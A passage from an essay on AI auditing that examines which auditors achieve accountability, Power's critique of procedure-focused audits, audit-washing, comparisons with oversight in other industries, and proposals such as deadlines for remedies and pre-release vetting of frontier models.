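Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by the newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about the Justice Department's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements and helped end the use of a liver-transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. Campaigners often succeeded through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against benefit cuts that an algorithm had calculated for disabled people. In Britain, the legal campaign group Foxglove helped overturn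 the algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades.

These auditors named a specific target, asked for a specific change and took their findings to someone who could order it. Academics more often treated publication as the end of the work and rarely demanded concrete changes. Only 14% of the abstracts of their studies of products, models and algorithms included the word "accountability".

A regulator can handle several of the steps between audit and consequence itself. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, for example, can audit an organisation, judge what it finds and impose a fine. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the office's fine against TikTok for misusing children's data, which Birhane and colleagues put at £12.7 million. A hired auditor is in a much weaker position. After an audit by ORCAA, HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces. By then a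 privacy group had also complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, so it's hard to say how much the audit contributed.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goals, target, scope and communication can matter more than whether the auditor is internal or external, or whether the audit takes place before or after release. Internal auditors can struggle to persuade their own managers to act, and companies can ignore external auditors.

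This comparison is uneven because the review searched academic conferences systematically but chose prominent organisations in the other fields. ProPublica's best-known investigations will seem more effective than an average conference paper, and the review can't show whether the average newspaper audit achieves much. Academic work can also take years to have an effect. Gender Shades, an academic study, gave later auditors a method to copy. The review is therefore better evidence of how audits succeed than of how often each kind of auditor succeeds.

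### When auditors check procedures instead of results

A more basic criticism is that auditing can change organisations for the worse. Power (1999) argues in *The Audit Society* that auditing grew in response to political demands for accountability and control, and that audits often can't deliver what people expect of them. Organisations formalise their work to make it auditable, and their internal control systems take on a public role. The auditor then checks whether the controls are in order, which is easier than judging the work itself. Power adds that audits impose their own values on organisations and often have harmful side effects.

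An auditor at a bank might check that every alarm about the bank's chatbot has a signed explanation. A year later, every alarm could have one because staff have become quicker at writing them. The audit result would then improve even though the chatbot made as many mistakes as before and customers were no better off.

Birhane and colleagues found that regulators' AI audits tend to examine procedures more than results. The vague duties in the EU's Digital Services Act push its auditors to do the same.

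Power's later work provides much of the reply. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics had found in *The Audit Society*: it concentrated on the UK, it lacked a theory of how the effects of auditing persist, and it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", or choose cases because they show the effect in question. Someone who studies only the organisations that auditing has harmed can't tell how often it helps. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) supplies a theory of the mechanism, in which auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even strengthen them.

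AI outputs are also easier to check directly than much of what auditors examine. An auditor can regrade 1,500 of a chatbot's logged answers but can't reread a year of a hospital's bedside conversations. Auditors of hiring tools and chatbots have less excuse for checking only paperwork. The criticism applies more strongly to claims about catastrophic risks, where the harm hasn't happened and an auditor may have little to examine besides the company's precautions.

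Kim and colleagues have almost the opposite complaint. They agree that AI audits rarely lead to accountability, but they think one reason is that auditors concentrate on a model's results and don't learn enough about the organisation around it. An auditor who reads only outputs may find that the chatbot omits exemptions without finding out who wrote the grading rule, and the bank could repeat the mistake in its next product. The two complaints are compatible, because an auditor can check results to establish whether there is a fault and check procedures to help find who should fix it. Problems arise mainly when an auditor uses one kind of check to draw conclusions about what the other covers.

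### Unearned credibility

A weak audit may be worse than none, because people trust a system more after it passes. *Can AI be Accountable?* uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that powerful organisations use to appear accountable without being so. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites New York's hiring law as a mandate that seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

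Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault and auditors never fail a sound system. A strong audit that catches 80% of the faulty systems would pass 760, of which 60 (8%) are faulty. A weak audit that catches 10% would pass 970, of which 270 (28%) are faulty. Since 30% were faulty before any audit, passing the weak one is almost no evidence that a system is sound. A customer who mistakes the weak audit for the strong one would underestimate the risk of a serious fault by more than two-thirds.

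*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a forum post written from the perspective of the campaign group ControlAI, goes further, arguing that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies and that evaluators claim to be independent of those companies but aren't. On this view, a company should have to show that its model is safe before releasing it. Once outsiders start testing for danger, the public may assume that a model is safe unless the testers find a problem.

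This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluations, but not to evaluation in general. Who bears the burden of proof depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The evaluators bear it if the developer may release its model anyway, and the developer bears it if it has to wait, even if the tests are the same. Outside tests can even help those who want stricter rules, because a legislator who proposes a limit needs evidence that models can exceed it.

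The risk that a weak audit falsely reassures people should be weighed against what they would rely on without outside auditors, which would mostly be the company's own statements. A weak audit that reports its sample, access and payment at least gives critics details to challenge. Critics could accuse HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit because they could compare the report with the company's announcement. A weak audit loses this advantage when the company publishes only the fact that it passed, because readers then cannot tell it from a strong one.

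### What other industries add

Brundage and colleagues observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The Belfer Center study compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Parts of these exist in current AI rules:

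| Mechanism | Example from another industry | Closest equivalent in AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel access | The US Food and Drug Administration can inspect drug factories and their records | Illinois's SB 315: developers must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs |
| Deadline for remedy | US audit firms have 12 months to fix weaknesses in their quality control before the PCAOB may publish its criticism of them | Digital Services Act: a month to accept the auditor's recommendations or justify rejecting them |
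| Re-inspection | The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year | Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act and SB 315 |
| Liability | US carmakers must repair safety defects at their own expense | Digital Services Act: fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the law |

Legislators have found access the easiest mechanism to write down, though not always clearly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They report that evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and information. A company could call a week of queries appropriate, and the evaluator would have no clear text to cite against it.

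The PCAOB's deadline cleverly gives audit firms a reason to fix weaknesses quickly and satisfy the inspectors that the fixes work, because a firm that does so in time keeps the criticism out of the public report. But this means the public never learns about many of the problems. Keeping a problem private would be reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a poor choice for a hiring tool that had already rejected people unfairly, because those people would need to know about the fault to claim compensation.

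Of the AI rules, the Digital Services Act comes closest to having every step needed to turn audit findings into consequences. A regulator receives the audit report, the company must respond by a deadline, another audit follows the next year, and fines are large. The Act's weak point is that the company only has to respond in writing within the one-month deadline. It doesn't need to have a working fix by then, and any fix may go untested until the next yearly audit.

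American rules have larger gaps. California's new laws on auditors don't require anyone to have an audit. New York City can fine an employer for not posting an audit of its hiring tool, but not for a low impact ratio. An AI developer with a bad audit report often faces no penalty comparable to those in Gujarat.

Insurers could act on audit findings without waiting for a regulator. An August article in Fortune (2026) argued that the FRONTIER Act would make frontier AI risks insurable by creating a profession of independent verifiers. Insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk to base prices on. With one, they could charge a developer more until it fixed a fault, much as a fire insurer might charge more for a building without sprinklers. But companies buy this kind of insurance because they expect to pay for the harm they cause, so a higher premium won't worry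 a developer much if it doubts that a court would ever hold it liable.

A stricter approach is to require models to pass an audit before release. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting of frontier models and compares them with cars, medicine and nuclear energy, which the US regulates before they reach the public. But a drug company needs the regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine, whereas US carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator relies heavily on recalls. Drug-style approval would give developers the strongest reason to respond to findings, because an unresolved finding would keep the product off the market.

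Letting a regulator block or approve releases would also rely most heavily on the tests. CFR notes that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models reach the top of the scale on benchmarks, and nobody reports the uncertainty in the results. A regulator relying on such tests would sometimes block a useful model or approve a dangerous one.

Legislators could start by requiring developers to answer every significant adverse finding by a fixed date, stating what they have changed or why they have changed nothing, and then to let the evaluator repeat the test. This smaller rule wouldn't need agreed safety thresholds. Sensitive answers could go to a regulator instead of the public. A developer could still refuse to fix a fault, but it would have to give its reasons to someone who could question them.
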